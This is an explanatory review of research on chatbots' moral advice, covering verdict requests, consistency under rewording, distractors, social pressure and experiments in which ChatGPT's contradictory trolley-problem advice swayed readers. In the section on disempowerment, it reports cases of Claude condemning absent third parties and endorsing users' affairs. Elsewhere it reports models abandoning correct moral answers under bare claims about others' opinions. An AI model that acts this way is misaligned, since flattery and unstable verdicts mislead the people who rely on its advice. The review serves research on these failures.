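There is better evidence that the chatbot's behaviour matters. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed 95,405 messages from a three-week study that randomly assigned 1,015 people to talk regularly to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that challenged them or a balanced one. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups should come from the chatbots. Verdict requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% of those to the challenging one and 4.4% of those to the balanced one (*p* < 0.001).

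The effect is small. The average participant sent 94 messages over the three weeks, so one percentage point is about one extra verdict request per person. But flattery and contradiction had about the same effect, which suggests that people ask a chatbot for more verdicts when it takes a side, whether or not it agrees with them.

People made more requests of the affirming chatbot over the three weeks (*r* = 0.62, *p* = 0.03), mostly because they more often asked it to interpret. With the challenging chatbot, the increase fell just short of significance (*r* = 0.55, *p* = 0.06), and people increasingly asked it to judge. Requests to the balanced chatbot also trended upwards (*r* = 0.40, *p* = 0.19), so it isn't clear that the three trends differ.

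### Making the answers less like verdicts

A chatbot can decline to give the verdict someone asks for. If the woman asks "Should I tell her?", it could answer "Yes, and soon." Or it could ask what her friend has said about wanting to know such things, and describe what tends to follow when people speak up or stay silent. Some philosophers think a moral advisor should work mainly by asking questions. Cheng and colleagues tried prompting and retraining models to answer more in this way.

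To test prompting, the researchers added a sentence about what the user wants. Models gave verdicts less often when told that the user wanted to figure the matter out, and more often when told that the user wanted a fast answer. A general instruction to think about the user's long-term goals had no significant effect. When the researchers let each model choose the user's goal itself, the three commercial models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) chose a fast answer about half the time. Four small open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, did so at most 8% of the time.

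To retrain the models, the researchers took 6,821 prompts that a model had answered with a verdict and had Gemini write a less verdict-like answer to each. They then used direct preference optimization, a training method that makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. They could retrain only the four open-weight models, and doing so reduced verdicts about as much as prompting did.

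The models that gave the fewest verdicts also got the lowest scores from a program that rates answer quality. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, which such programs tend to rate as less immediately helpful. Cheng and colleagues showed 198 people ten prompts each, with the original verdict and the retrained answer side by side. People asked only to choose the answer they preferred picked the retrained one 46% of the time, compared with 53% for people told to imagine that they wanted to reason about the situation and develop their own interpretation.

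People preferred verdicts in the moment and the other answers for thinking things through, but neither preference was strong. The 53% is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and participants were judging answers to other people's problems. A developer who replaced verdicts with questions would disappoint some users, though judging by these numbers, probably fewer than one might fear. Whether people who get such answers later ask for fewer verdicts is untested.

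### When people hand over moral judgment altogether

Asking a chatbot once whether it would be wrong to keep quiet is harmless enough. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for those in which the chatbot's values might replace the user's. About 60% of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced.

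In their framework, a conversation disempowers someone to the extent that it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgments less true to her own values, or her actions less in line with those values. Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. For value judgments, the scale has four levels:

- None: the chatbot helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives.
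- Mild: she occasionally asks for its opinion on values but keeps the final say.
- Moderate: she regularly asks it to judge right and wrong, as in "tell me if I'm a good person".
- Severe: she systematically hands over moral judgment, as in "I only trust your ethical guidance".

This scale doesn't measure whether the advice is good. If a chatbot talks a vindictive man into forgiving his brother, and forgiveness isn't among his values, he counts as disempowered. Sharma and colleagues accept this because they think each person has to discover their own values. Someone who thinks some values are better than others will worry less about such cases, and may find the scale too lenient when a chatbot faithfully helps a cruel person act on his values.

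Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. Anthropic reports severe potential for distorted value judgments in about 1 conversation in 2,100, moderate potential in 1 in 210 and mild potential in 1 in 70, or about 1 in 51 altogether. The rates were much higher in personal conversations. About 8% of those on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion.

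A smaller model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 then assigned the levels. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is an easy test on a four-level scale, since a grader that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

Nearly all the users in the moderate and severe conversations about values had asked for the judgment, with questions like "am I wrong?", and few objected to the answer. Most often, Claude judged the character of someone it knew only from the user's account, typically a partner, relative or colleague, and called them toxic, narcissistic or abusive. One group of severe conversations came from people having affairs. Claude described their spouses as emotionally dead and the affairs as a way of choosing authenticity,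 without asking what the users thought about fidelity.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had been realized, such as expressions of regret. They found none for value judgments in the 1.5 million conversations. This is weak reassurance, because a person would have to notice the change and return to the same conversation to mention it.

The researchers examined a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that the distortion had actually occurred, partly because those signs include the user expressing regret. Users who rate conversations may also not be typical.

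If developers train on such ratings, they could end up rewarding verdicts. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that stands in for human raters during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, in which Claude takes over the user's judgment, and sampled 32 answers to each. Selecting the answers that the preference model scored highest barely changed how often they were disempowering. Training with that model probably wouldn't make such answers more common, but it wouldn't eliminate them.

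## How good and how stable the moral advice is

A chatbot can give excellent reasons for a verdict that it would have reversed if the person had told the story differently. Suppose a woman knows that her friend's partner is cheating and asks, "Should I tell her?" The chatbot answers that friends owe each other the truth, and explains how to break the news gently. Later she pastes in the same facts as a story about "a woman" and "her friend", and it answers that outsiders should stay out of other people's relationships, again with kind and sensible reasons. The example is invented, but readers who saw only one of these answers might well rate it six out of seven, whichever one they saw.

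A chatbot is morally consistent if it gives the same judgment on cases that differ only in morally irrelevant ways, such as wording. High ratings for single answers don't measure this. Consistent advice can also be wrong, as it often would be if a chatbot told everyone to speak up about every affair.

### Chatbots against a newspaper ethicist

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a weekly New York Times column. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice with that of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated the advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's answers as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally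 nuanced.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that the raters were lay people who didn't know who had written what, and that GPT-4o's training data may have overlapped with some of the columns. Their own study, from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, avoided this overlap by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the release of GPT-4, the model they tested. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would imitate his style.

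*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) describes the pilot for this study. The raters were 17 clergy and academics with expertise in ethics, 69 MBA students, and 100 people from an online platform. Some rated single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7, and others saw both answers and chose the more useful one. None knew the source of the answers. The single ratings showed no significant difference and rule out an advantage for Appiah of more than about a quarter of a point.

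In the direct choices, participants preferred GPT-4 57% of the time. The figure was 59.6% in the online group, 55.5% among the experts and 51.3% among the students, and only the online group's preference was statistically significant. Only 11 experts made these choices, and the confidence interval for their preference runs from roughly 34% to 75%, so the experts might favour either source by a wide margin.

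The main experiment randomly divided 642 lay people into three groups.

| What the group saw | What the researchers asked | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT? | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | Which piece of advice is more useful? | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | Which piece of advice is more useful? | 53.7% |

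Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, which publicised the study in July 2026, reported that initially resistant participants became more accepting as they saw the quality of the advice. But each participant was in only one group, so the experiment didn't observe anyone changing their mind. The question also changed between the first row and the second, which Meincke and colleagues acknowledge may explain some of the increase. Someone can find a chatbot's answer more useful and still prefer to ask a person for advice. The last two rows allow a cleaner comparison, in which the AI did about seven points worse with the label.

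On four of the 20 dilemmas, including one about moving unattended beach gear, people chose GPT-4 less often once they could read both its answer and Appiah's. These dilemmas were less emotional than the rest, and Appiah said clearly what to do, while GPT-4 was more abstract.

### What the ratings leave out

Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own publication, that everyone now has access to "the highest quality ethical advice". His experiments measured only how useful readers found one text compared with another. In emails with the researchers, Appiah said the result came from the AI's persuasiveness and from its having found a "cultural average".

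Under either explanation, readers would rate the advice highly whether or not it was right. Most readers will like a fluent answer that repeats what they already believe. A century ago, such an answer might have been that a woman should go back to a violent husband, and many readers would have found it useful.

Raters also respond to how the advice is written. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations without knowing their source, and they rated GPT-4's higher than those of undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes this result to style. In the Wharton study, GPT-4 imitated Appiah's style, which removes some of the stylistic difference, but the ratings still can't show whether an argument is good or just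 smoothly written.

In the main Wharton experiment, raters gave both Appiah's and GPT-4's answers around 5 out of 7. If Appiah advised a reader to confess and GPT-4 advised the same reader to stay silent, similar scores would mean that the raters had endorsed contradictory advice. A simple check would be to compare the scores in cases where the two disagreed.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test that compared 940 people's moral ratings of 60 situations with ratings by GPT-4o and an older model, text-davinci-003. The models' ratings correlated highly with the people's but clearly differed from them in 52 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts more favourably than people did, and bad acts more harshly. A correlation can miss such differences. If people rate three acts 3, 4 and 5 and a model rates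 them 1, 4 and 7, the correlation is perfect, although two ratings are off by two points. Even a model that matched people exactly would, like Delphi, only reproduce popular opinion.

### Retelling the same quarrel

The most detailed test of stability comes from van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers judge who was in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote each post in eleven ways, with instructions to keep the moral conflict the same. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites, and both judged that every one preserved the conflict. The rewrites were of three kinds:

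- Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one.
- Viewpoint changes retold the story in the third person, or kept the first person but replaced the forum's jargon and ended with "Am I at fault?"
- Persuasion cues added or changed a line, for example "Most people I talked to say I overreacted."

Four models, all since replaced by newer ones, judged every version. They could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. The researchers ran each original post three times, took the majority verdict, and counted a flip whenever a rewrite produced a different verdict.

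| Model | Originals on which the three runs disagreed | Flips after surface edits | Flips after viewpoint changes | Flips after persuasion cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits mostly had no more effect than rerunning the same post. But the first column overstates the models' noise, because it counts a post if any of three runs differed, while a flip depends on a single run. If each unchanged post were run once more, the result would probably differ from the majority on about 3% to 6% of posts. Surface edits therefore seem to have a small effect of their own, most clearly in GPT-4.1.

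Changing the viewpoint had a much larger effect. Third-person retellings flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and first-person versions without the jargon flipped 21.3%. The second set kept the original narrator, so much of the effect may come from removing the forum's style. More than half of the original verdicts blamed only the other party, as verdicts on the forum often do. A model that detects the forum's style may reproduce this pattern.

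Across all the rewrites, 12.4% of verdicts flipped, and 58% of those flips changed whether the narrator was to blame at all. Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, flipping 8.9% of the time, while verdicts that blamed everyone flipped 50.6% of the time. The paper gives two figures for verdicts that blamed no one, 54.0% and 30.2%. The rates by verdict also imply that at least 18% flipped overall, which conflicts with the 12.4% figure. Given these inconsistencies, the ranking of verdicts by stability is probably more reliable than the rates themselves.

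In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's request for Earl Grey tea because caffeine gives her severe anxiety. Three of the four models blamed no one and the fourth blamed her. When the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him. Defending oneself also raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by an average of 1.9 percentage points, which simple sycophancy would not produce.

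### Changing how the question asks for a verdict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the format of the request while keeping the posts the same. Their standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. Asking for the explanation first flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, flipped 22.5%. Claude 3.7 was the most stable under both changes, flipping 13% and 11% of its verdicts. GPT-4.1, the most stable model when the story changed, flipped 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved.

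The largest change came from removing the instructions and sending only the post. Another model sorted these free-form replies into the five categories, and 55.0% no longer matched the standard verdict. Some of this is sorting error, since two human annotators agreed on only 66% of such replies. But the share of replies that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% gave no verdict.

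This format is also the closest to ordinary use. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel don't usually tell it to choose one of five labels, so a model that gives harsh verdicts in a test may give mild ones in conversation.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva identify format as the main reason verdicts flip, but their comparison exaggerates how much more it matters than other causes. They tested formats on a sample with equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, so the kinds that flip easily made up a larger share of the sample than of the full set of posts.

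Four models that produce working text before answering (o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B) flipped 19.4% of verdicts across formats, so the extra reasoning helped little if at all. Verdicts were less stable when the working text included a check of the conclusion, probably because the models checked most often on hard cases.

### Smells, feelings and other people's opinions

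Researchers had found such weaknesses in earlier models too. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) cites *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which found an amplified omission bias. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm done by acting more severely than equal harm done by failing to act. In the case of the affair, it would favour keeping quiet. The 2025 study also found that a model's decision could flip depending on how a yes-or-no question was worded, so "Should I tell her?" and "Should I keep it from her?" could both get a no.

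Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, 2026) placed short, unrelated stories before moral questions. A pleasant story might describe a picnic, a neutral one getting ready for work, and an unpleasant one a foul smell. They tested three small models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3) and the much larger GPT-4.1.

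Unpleasant stories generally made the models less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule. In Llama, the probability fell by more than 30 points on average, even in clear cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered it in Llama. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by only about 10 points in the most affected model, so adding a story of any kind accounts for much of Llama's drop.

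GPT-4.1 was steadier. Its judgments of other people's behaviour didn't shift significantly on either short everyday situations or Reddit posts, but unpleasant stories did affect its own choices in the clear cases.

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added the actor's emotion to descriptions of acts. For example, "Buying a purebred puppy" became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy", or the same sentence with "remorse" instead of "joy". Seven models (two Llamas, two Qwens, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash) rated the moral acceptability of each version from 1 to 7. Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. Ratings from the smaller Qwen, which has 8 billion parameters, changed most, rising by an average of 1.21 points with positive emotions and falling by 1.15 with negative ones. Ratings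 from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less.

Saim and Jiang found that adding emotions to claims reversed up to 20% of binary judgments. They used groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two not. For example, a woman may reasonably expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it's her birthday, but not because she cheated on him. They added the same emotion to all four claims and counted a reversal when the unreasonable pair then got the higher average rating. Larger models generally shifted less.

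Kim and Flanigan tested how models respond to other people's opinions. They asked nine models questions with two possible answers, then repeated each question with a claim, given without reasons, that experts or most people favoured one answer. They measured how often a model corrected a wrong answer when the claim was right, and how often it abandoned a right answer when the claim was wrong. Dividing the first rate by the second shows how selective the model is. A ratio of 1 means that it changes its answer at the same rate whether the claim is right or wrong.

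The average ratio was 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral questions, where models corrected 36.8% of their wrong answers and abandoned 37.1% of their right ones. Kim and Flanigan call this "directional blindness" and argue that models lack a stable moral reference to check the pressure against.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. Before any pressure, the models matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, the labels "right" and "wrong" are arbitrary when applied to them, and the ratio should be near 1. This is the benchmark that contains the dinner claims, so the chance-level score may also reflect a problem with how the researchers presented the questions.

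The experiment still shows that a bare claim about other people's opinions can change a model's moral answer. GPT-4o abandoned 13.1% of its right answers and Llama 3.1 70B abandoned 10.4%, compared with 68.2% for GPT-4o-mini. Larger models weren't reliably better at resisting this pressure. The smallest Llama, with 1 billion parameters, abandoned only 11.5%. The other five models (two more Llamas, a Mistral and two Qwens) fell between the lowest and highest rates. Across all nine, models that knew more facts were no better at resisting misleading moral pressure. Telling the models to judge independently made them yield less to pressure toward either right or wrong answers, while asking them to reason step by step made them yield more to both.

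### When a verdict ought to change

A chatbot's moral advice should depend on the facts, so its verdict should sometimes change. A change is a fault when the new wording gives no reason to judge differently, for example when the only difference is the weather, a foul smell earlier in the day or the position of the instructions.

Other changes in these experiments do add information. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that a model may reasonably take it into account. Other people's opinions are also evidence if those people know the facts and aren't all the user's allies.

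Emotions are harder to classify. Some of Saim and Jiang's sentences began with "Feeling" and others with "Out of", which gives a motive. A father who cuts off his daughter's internet out of compassion is arguably doing something different from one who does it out of anger. However, human ratings of these sentences didn't shift systematically as the models' did, which suggests that the models overreact.

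It may even be reasonable for a chatbot to judge a conflict differently depending on who describes it. Someone describing her own quarrel has an interest in the outcome, so a careful listener may doubt parts of her story that would be believable from a neutral narrator. But a chatbot that discounts the user's account should tell her so, rather than give only a verdict.

Close cases also need separate treatment, because a small shift in probability can reverse the verdict. If a model gives "tell her" a probability of 0.52 and "don't" 0.48, a drop of five points for "tell her" makes "don't" the likelier verdict, while the same drop from 0.95 leaves the verdict unchanged. The flips in the Reddit study were most common where a model already varied between runs, so many of them may reflect small shifts on balanced questions. In such cases, stating either verdict with confidence is a bigger fault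 than the flip. ChatGPT did this in December 2022, when it argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five. An answer that called the decision close, and said that it depended on whether the friend would want to know, could stay the same when the story is retold.

The woman can run a rough version of these tests by telling the story in a new conversation as her friend or the partner might tell it. If the verdict changes although the facts haven't, the first answer depended partly on how she told the story. She still has to decide whether a consistent verdict is right.

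## Contradictory advice on the trolley problem and its effect on readers

Moral advice that changes with the wording of the question does little harm if people ignore it. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested whether people ignore such advice from a chatbot. They used the trolley problem, a pair of thought experiments that philosophers have argued about since the 1960s and 1970s. In both, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the bridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger off a bridge into its path, which will kill him.

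Both versions trade one life for five. Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much good they do overall, tend to accept the trade in both. Followers of Kant object to pushing the stranger because it treats him as a mere means, using his body to stop the trolley. The switch is less clear for them, because turning the trolley would save the five even if the other track were empty. Most people approve of using the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger.

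### How the experiment worked

On 14 December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, the researchers asked it several versions of one question, such as "Would it be right to sacrifice one person to save five others?", each time in a new conversation. ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it, and the researchers kept three answers of each kind.

A week later, the researchers recruited 1,851 US residents for a five-minute online survey that paid $1.25. Each person read one version of the trolley problem and one of ChatGPT's answers, then judged whether the sacrifice was right. Some participants were told that the answer came from ChatGPT, "an AI-powered chatbot, which uses deep learning to talk like a human". Others read the same answer but were told only that it came from "a moral advisor". The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of 24 conditions,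 which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two sources and three versions of each answer.

After the experiment, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about who had given the advice and which side it had taken. Only 767 (41%) answered both correctly. The researchers analysed only these participants, as planned in their preregistration.

### How far the advice moved people

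The same team's follow-up paper, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), reports the percentages of people who thought it was right to push the stranger.

| Named source of the advice | After advice to sacrifice one | After advice not to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63% | 25% | 38 points |
| A moral advisor | 72% | 17% | 55 points |

So the majority view on pushing a man to his death depended on which answer people had read.

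Advice also affected judgments about the switch, by about the same amount whether it was attributed to ChatGPT (*z* = 3.76) or a moral advisor (*z* = 3.74). Here *z* is the effect divided by its margin of uncertainty, and values this high would almost never arise by chance. If the 767 people were spread evenly over the conditions, both values correspond to a gap of very roughly 25 points.

Krügel and colleagues conclude that the advice had almost the same effect whether or not people knew it came from a chatbot. That is fair for the switch dilemma but somewhat overstates the similarity for the bridge dilemma, where the gap between readers given opposite advice was 17 points smaller when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.054), but that is not a good reason to treat it as zero.

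The label also gave participants very little information. It left out that ChatGPT had argued the opposite when the researchers reworded the question. Someone who knew that might well have given the advice less weight, but the experiment can't show it. Science Media Centre Spain published an outside comment that the researchers don't report how well participants understood how ChatGPT produces its answers.

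### Whether people noticed the influence

The researchers asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. That number alone doesn't show widespread self-deception. Random assignment should make the groups alike before they read the advice, so a 38-point gap means the advice changed the judgments of at least 19% of people, averaged over the two groups. For example, if 44% would have approved of pushing without advice, 19% changed their minds in each group. If 25% would have approved, 38% changed their minds in one group and nobody did in the other. About 20% of all participants said they would have judged differently, which is close to what we would expect if people knew whether the advice had changed their judgment.

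Better evidence comes from using these answers to work out how each person would have judged without advice. The researchers reversed the judgments of those who said they would have judged differently and left the rest alone. If people had known whether the advice had swayed them, this would have eliminated the gap between the groups. But the gap remained significant for both dilemmas and both sources of advice, and it shrank measurably only for the moral advisor's advice on the bridge dilemma.

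Suppose a random fifth of participants had said they would have judged differently, whether or not the advice had swayed them. Reversing their judgments would change 63% and 25% to 58% and 35%, leaving a gap of 23 points. The results therefore suggest that people were bad at telling whether the advice had affected them. Krügel and colleagues make the stronger claim that people underestimate its influence.

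Participants may have found it too hard to say how they would have judged without the advice. Few people have already formed an opinion on whether to push a stranger off a bridge, so many participants had no earlier judgment to remember. They had to imagine one while the arguments they had just read were still in their minds. They also had more faith in themselves than in others. Only 67% thought that the other participants would have judged the same without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

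### No group without advice

Everyone in the experiment read advice, so the experiment only compared the judgments of people who had read opposite answers. It can't show whether the advice to push persuaded people, the advice not to push dissuaded them, or both.

Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, filled this gap with a Japanese sample. He first asked 111 people for their judgments without giving them advice, and 50.5% approved of using the switch and 22.5% of pushing the stranger. A few weeks later, another 1,814 people each read advice written by GPT-4, labeled as coming from either ChatGPT or an expert, and then answered one of four questions, two of which were about the trolley.

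Advice in either direction changed judgments about the switch. It had no significant effect on judgments about the bridge (*p* = 0.31), where the American study had found its largest effect. Ikeda suggests that logical arguments may do little against the strong negative feelings that pushing someone provokes, and that Japanese participants may have been especially resistant. He doesn't mention excluding people who forgot the advice, so inattentive readers may have made the measured effect smaller. Inattention can't be the whole explanation, though, because the advice did change judgments about the switch.

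If Americans without advice resemble Ikeda's participants, about a quarter would approve of pushing the stranger. In that case, ChatGPT's advice against pushing would have had almost no effect, and nearly all of the 38 points would have come from people ChatGPT persuaded to approve. This is a guess that applies results from one country to another, but most people disapprove of pushing the stranger, so advice to push him could change more people's minds.

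The two studies also differ on who is easiest to influence. In *How does ChatGPT deal with moral dilemmas?*, Ostermaier told Jørgensen (2023) he had a hunch that people follow ChatGPT more when they are less certain what to do, and he considered the bridge the tougher case. In the Japanese study, advice swayed people on the question that had split them evenly, but not on the one where most agreed. This fits his hunch only if the switch was the case that left people uncertain.

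In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff used a more direct method, asking the same people for their decision before and after the advice. He found that people stuck to their first decision much less often when the advice opposed it. Advice from AI and from humans had comparable effects.

### The people left out

Excluding 59% of participants is a more serious problem. The exclusion was reasonable, since people who never took in the advice can't show its effect, but it means the 38-point gap applies only to attentive readers. If the advice had no effect on the people who failed the recall questions, the gap among everyone who took the survey would be about 16 points (38 × 0.41).

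The recall questions could also have exaggerated the effect among those who remained, because people answered them after making their judgments. In a hypothetical example, 100 people read advice to push the stranger, and 40 approve of pushing him. Of the 60 who disapprove, 20 later misremember the advice as agreeing with them, so the researchers exclude them. This raises approval from 40% to 50% without anyone changing their mind. Nobody knows how often such misremembering actually happened. Registering the exclusion rule in advance stops researchers from choosing whom to exclude after seeing the results, but it doesn't prevent this bias.

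Bias of this kind probably didn't create the whole effect. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) excluded only 13 of 202 British participants from their first study and still found that opposite advice led to different judgments.

### A transcript about an unusual problem

Participants in the trolley experiment read ChatGPT's answer to someone else's question rather than asking their own, according to the questionnaire in the preprint *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023). The answer appeared on the same screen as the question they had to answer. The researchers' examples of questions put to ChatGPT mention neither a bridge nor a switch, so readers had to apply a general opinion about sacrificing one person to the particular case. In a real conversation, someone could have objected that pushing a man is different, and the chatbot might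 then have talked them out of the objection or changed its advice. Later experiments have measured judgments after real conversations.

The trolley problem is also very different from the questions people bring to chatbots. The woman who wonders whether to tell her friend about an affair knows the people involved and will have to live with the result. Landes and colleagues instead used six everyday conflicts. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. Participants read either selfish or altruistic advice from GPT-4o, attributed to either ChatGPT or a philosopher with a PhD, and rated what should be done on a 100-point scale. Average ratings differed by about 13 to 15 points between the two kinds of advice, whichever source was named.

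We can't directly compare points on a scale with the percentage who say yes, but the laptop result shows that advice also influences people's judgments about more ordinary dilemmas.

### A model that no longer exists

ChatGPT has changed since December 2022. Krügel and colleagues reported that by the time of their follow-up paper, it reliably recognized the trolley problem and no longer took a side. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put both dilemmas to two 2024 models 1,000 times each, asking for a yes or no and the number of deaths.

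| Question | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the lever? | 41.5% yes, 30.7% no | 99.2% yes, 0% no |
| Push the person? | 0% yes, 89.0% no | 40.1% yes, 19.4% no |

In the remaining cases the models evaded the question or refused to answer, and o1-mini refused a third of the time in the bridge dilemma. These models are outdated too, though newer ones can still change their verdicts when people reword a story. The age of the model matters less for the finding about readers, because a newer chatbot that wrote the same text would presumably have had the same effect on them.

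A chatbot's influence on a population can grow if its advice becomes more consistent. Suppose that half of its users read advice to push the stranger and half read advice not to, and that the advice has the effects found in 2022. Then 44% of all users would approve of pushing him. If all of them read the advice to push, 63% would approve.

Contradictory advice moves some readers towards the right answer and others away from it, whichever answer is right. This complicates the claim by Krügel and colleagues that ChatGPT "corrupts" its users' moral judgment. The advice does weaken the connection between people's judgments and their reasons, because their judgments depend partly on which answer ChatGPT happened to give. Consistent advice would remove that element of chance but could still be wrong, and philosophers don't agree on the right answer to the trolley problem.

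### Advice without reasons

Unlike earlier advice software, ChatGPT can argue for its recommendations, so its arguments seemed a likely source of its influence. The researchers tested this in May 2023. They reused two of the transcripts, one for the sacrifice and one against it, and made a second version of each that kept the sentence of advice but dropped the argument. All participants judged the bridge dilemma. The analysis covers the 1,269 people who passed recall questions like the earlier ones.

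| Named source | Reasons given | Approved after advice to push | After advice not to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| A moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| A moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The first result in the table closely matches that of the 2022 experiment. Removing the reasons made no significant difference for either source, and the gaps were slightly larger without them. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, ChatGPT's reasons could have added two or three points at most.

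Krügel and colleagues also found no significant difference between the sources. They compared all four versions of the advice at once, which can hide a difference that appears in only some of them. When the advice came with reasons, the gap was 14 points smaller for ChatGPT than for the moral advisor, and in 2022 it was 17 points smaller. A 14-point difference would arise by chance only about 4% of the time in groups of this size, so naming ChatGPT as the source probably makes its arguments a little less persuasive. Without reasons, the difference was only five points.

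The recall questions may have affected this experiment as well. Of the people who passed them, 681 had read advice to push the stranger and 588 had read advice not to. If the researchers assigned people to the two sides with equal probability, an imbalance this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. People who read advice to push were apparently more likely to pass, perhaps because that advice is easier to remember. The two groups may therefore have differed in more than the advice they read, though the imbalance is too small to explain gaps of 43 points or more.

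### Why bare advice works

Krügel and colleagues think that people follow advice to escape from the dilemma, because choosing between two terrible outcomes is distressing and any recommendation offers relief. Afterwards, people justify their choice to themselves by deciding that the advice was plausible or that the advisor had moral authority.

The evidence for the second step comes from ratings on a scale from 0 to 6. Among people who followed advice with reasons, those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave it less moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral advisor (2.79 versus 3.19). But they found the same text more plausible (4.31 versus 3.79). The researchers argue that people who followed a chatbot couldn't appeal to its authority, so they talked themselves into believing its advice made sense.

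These ratings come only from people who followed the advice, which allows a simpler explanation than rationalization. If people follow advice when its plausibility and the advisor's authority together are high enough, those who follow a source with little authority will mostly be people who found the advice very plausible from the start. Consistent with this, the difference in rated plausibility between the two sources falls from 0.52 to 0.19 points when participants who rejected the advice are included.

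The idea of escape is also hard to test with this experiment, which didn't measure distress or include an easy question for comparison. The published version, *Justification optional* (AI and Ethics, 2026), is more cautious and says that advice "might" offer an easy way out. The laptop case counts against distress as the main cause, because advice also moved judgments there, and few people would be very distressed over $100 and an uncle's old laptop.

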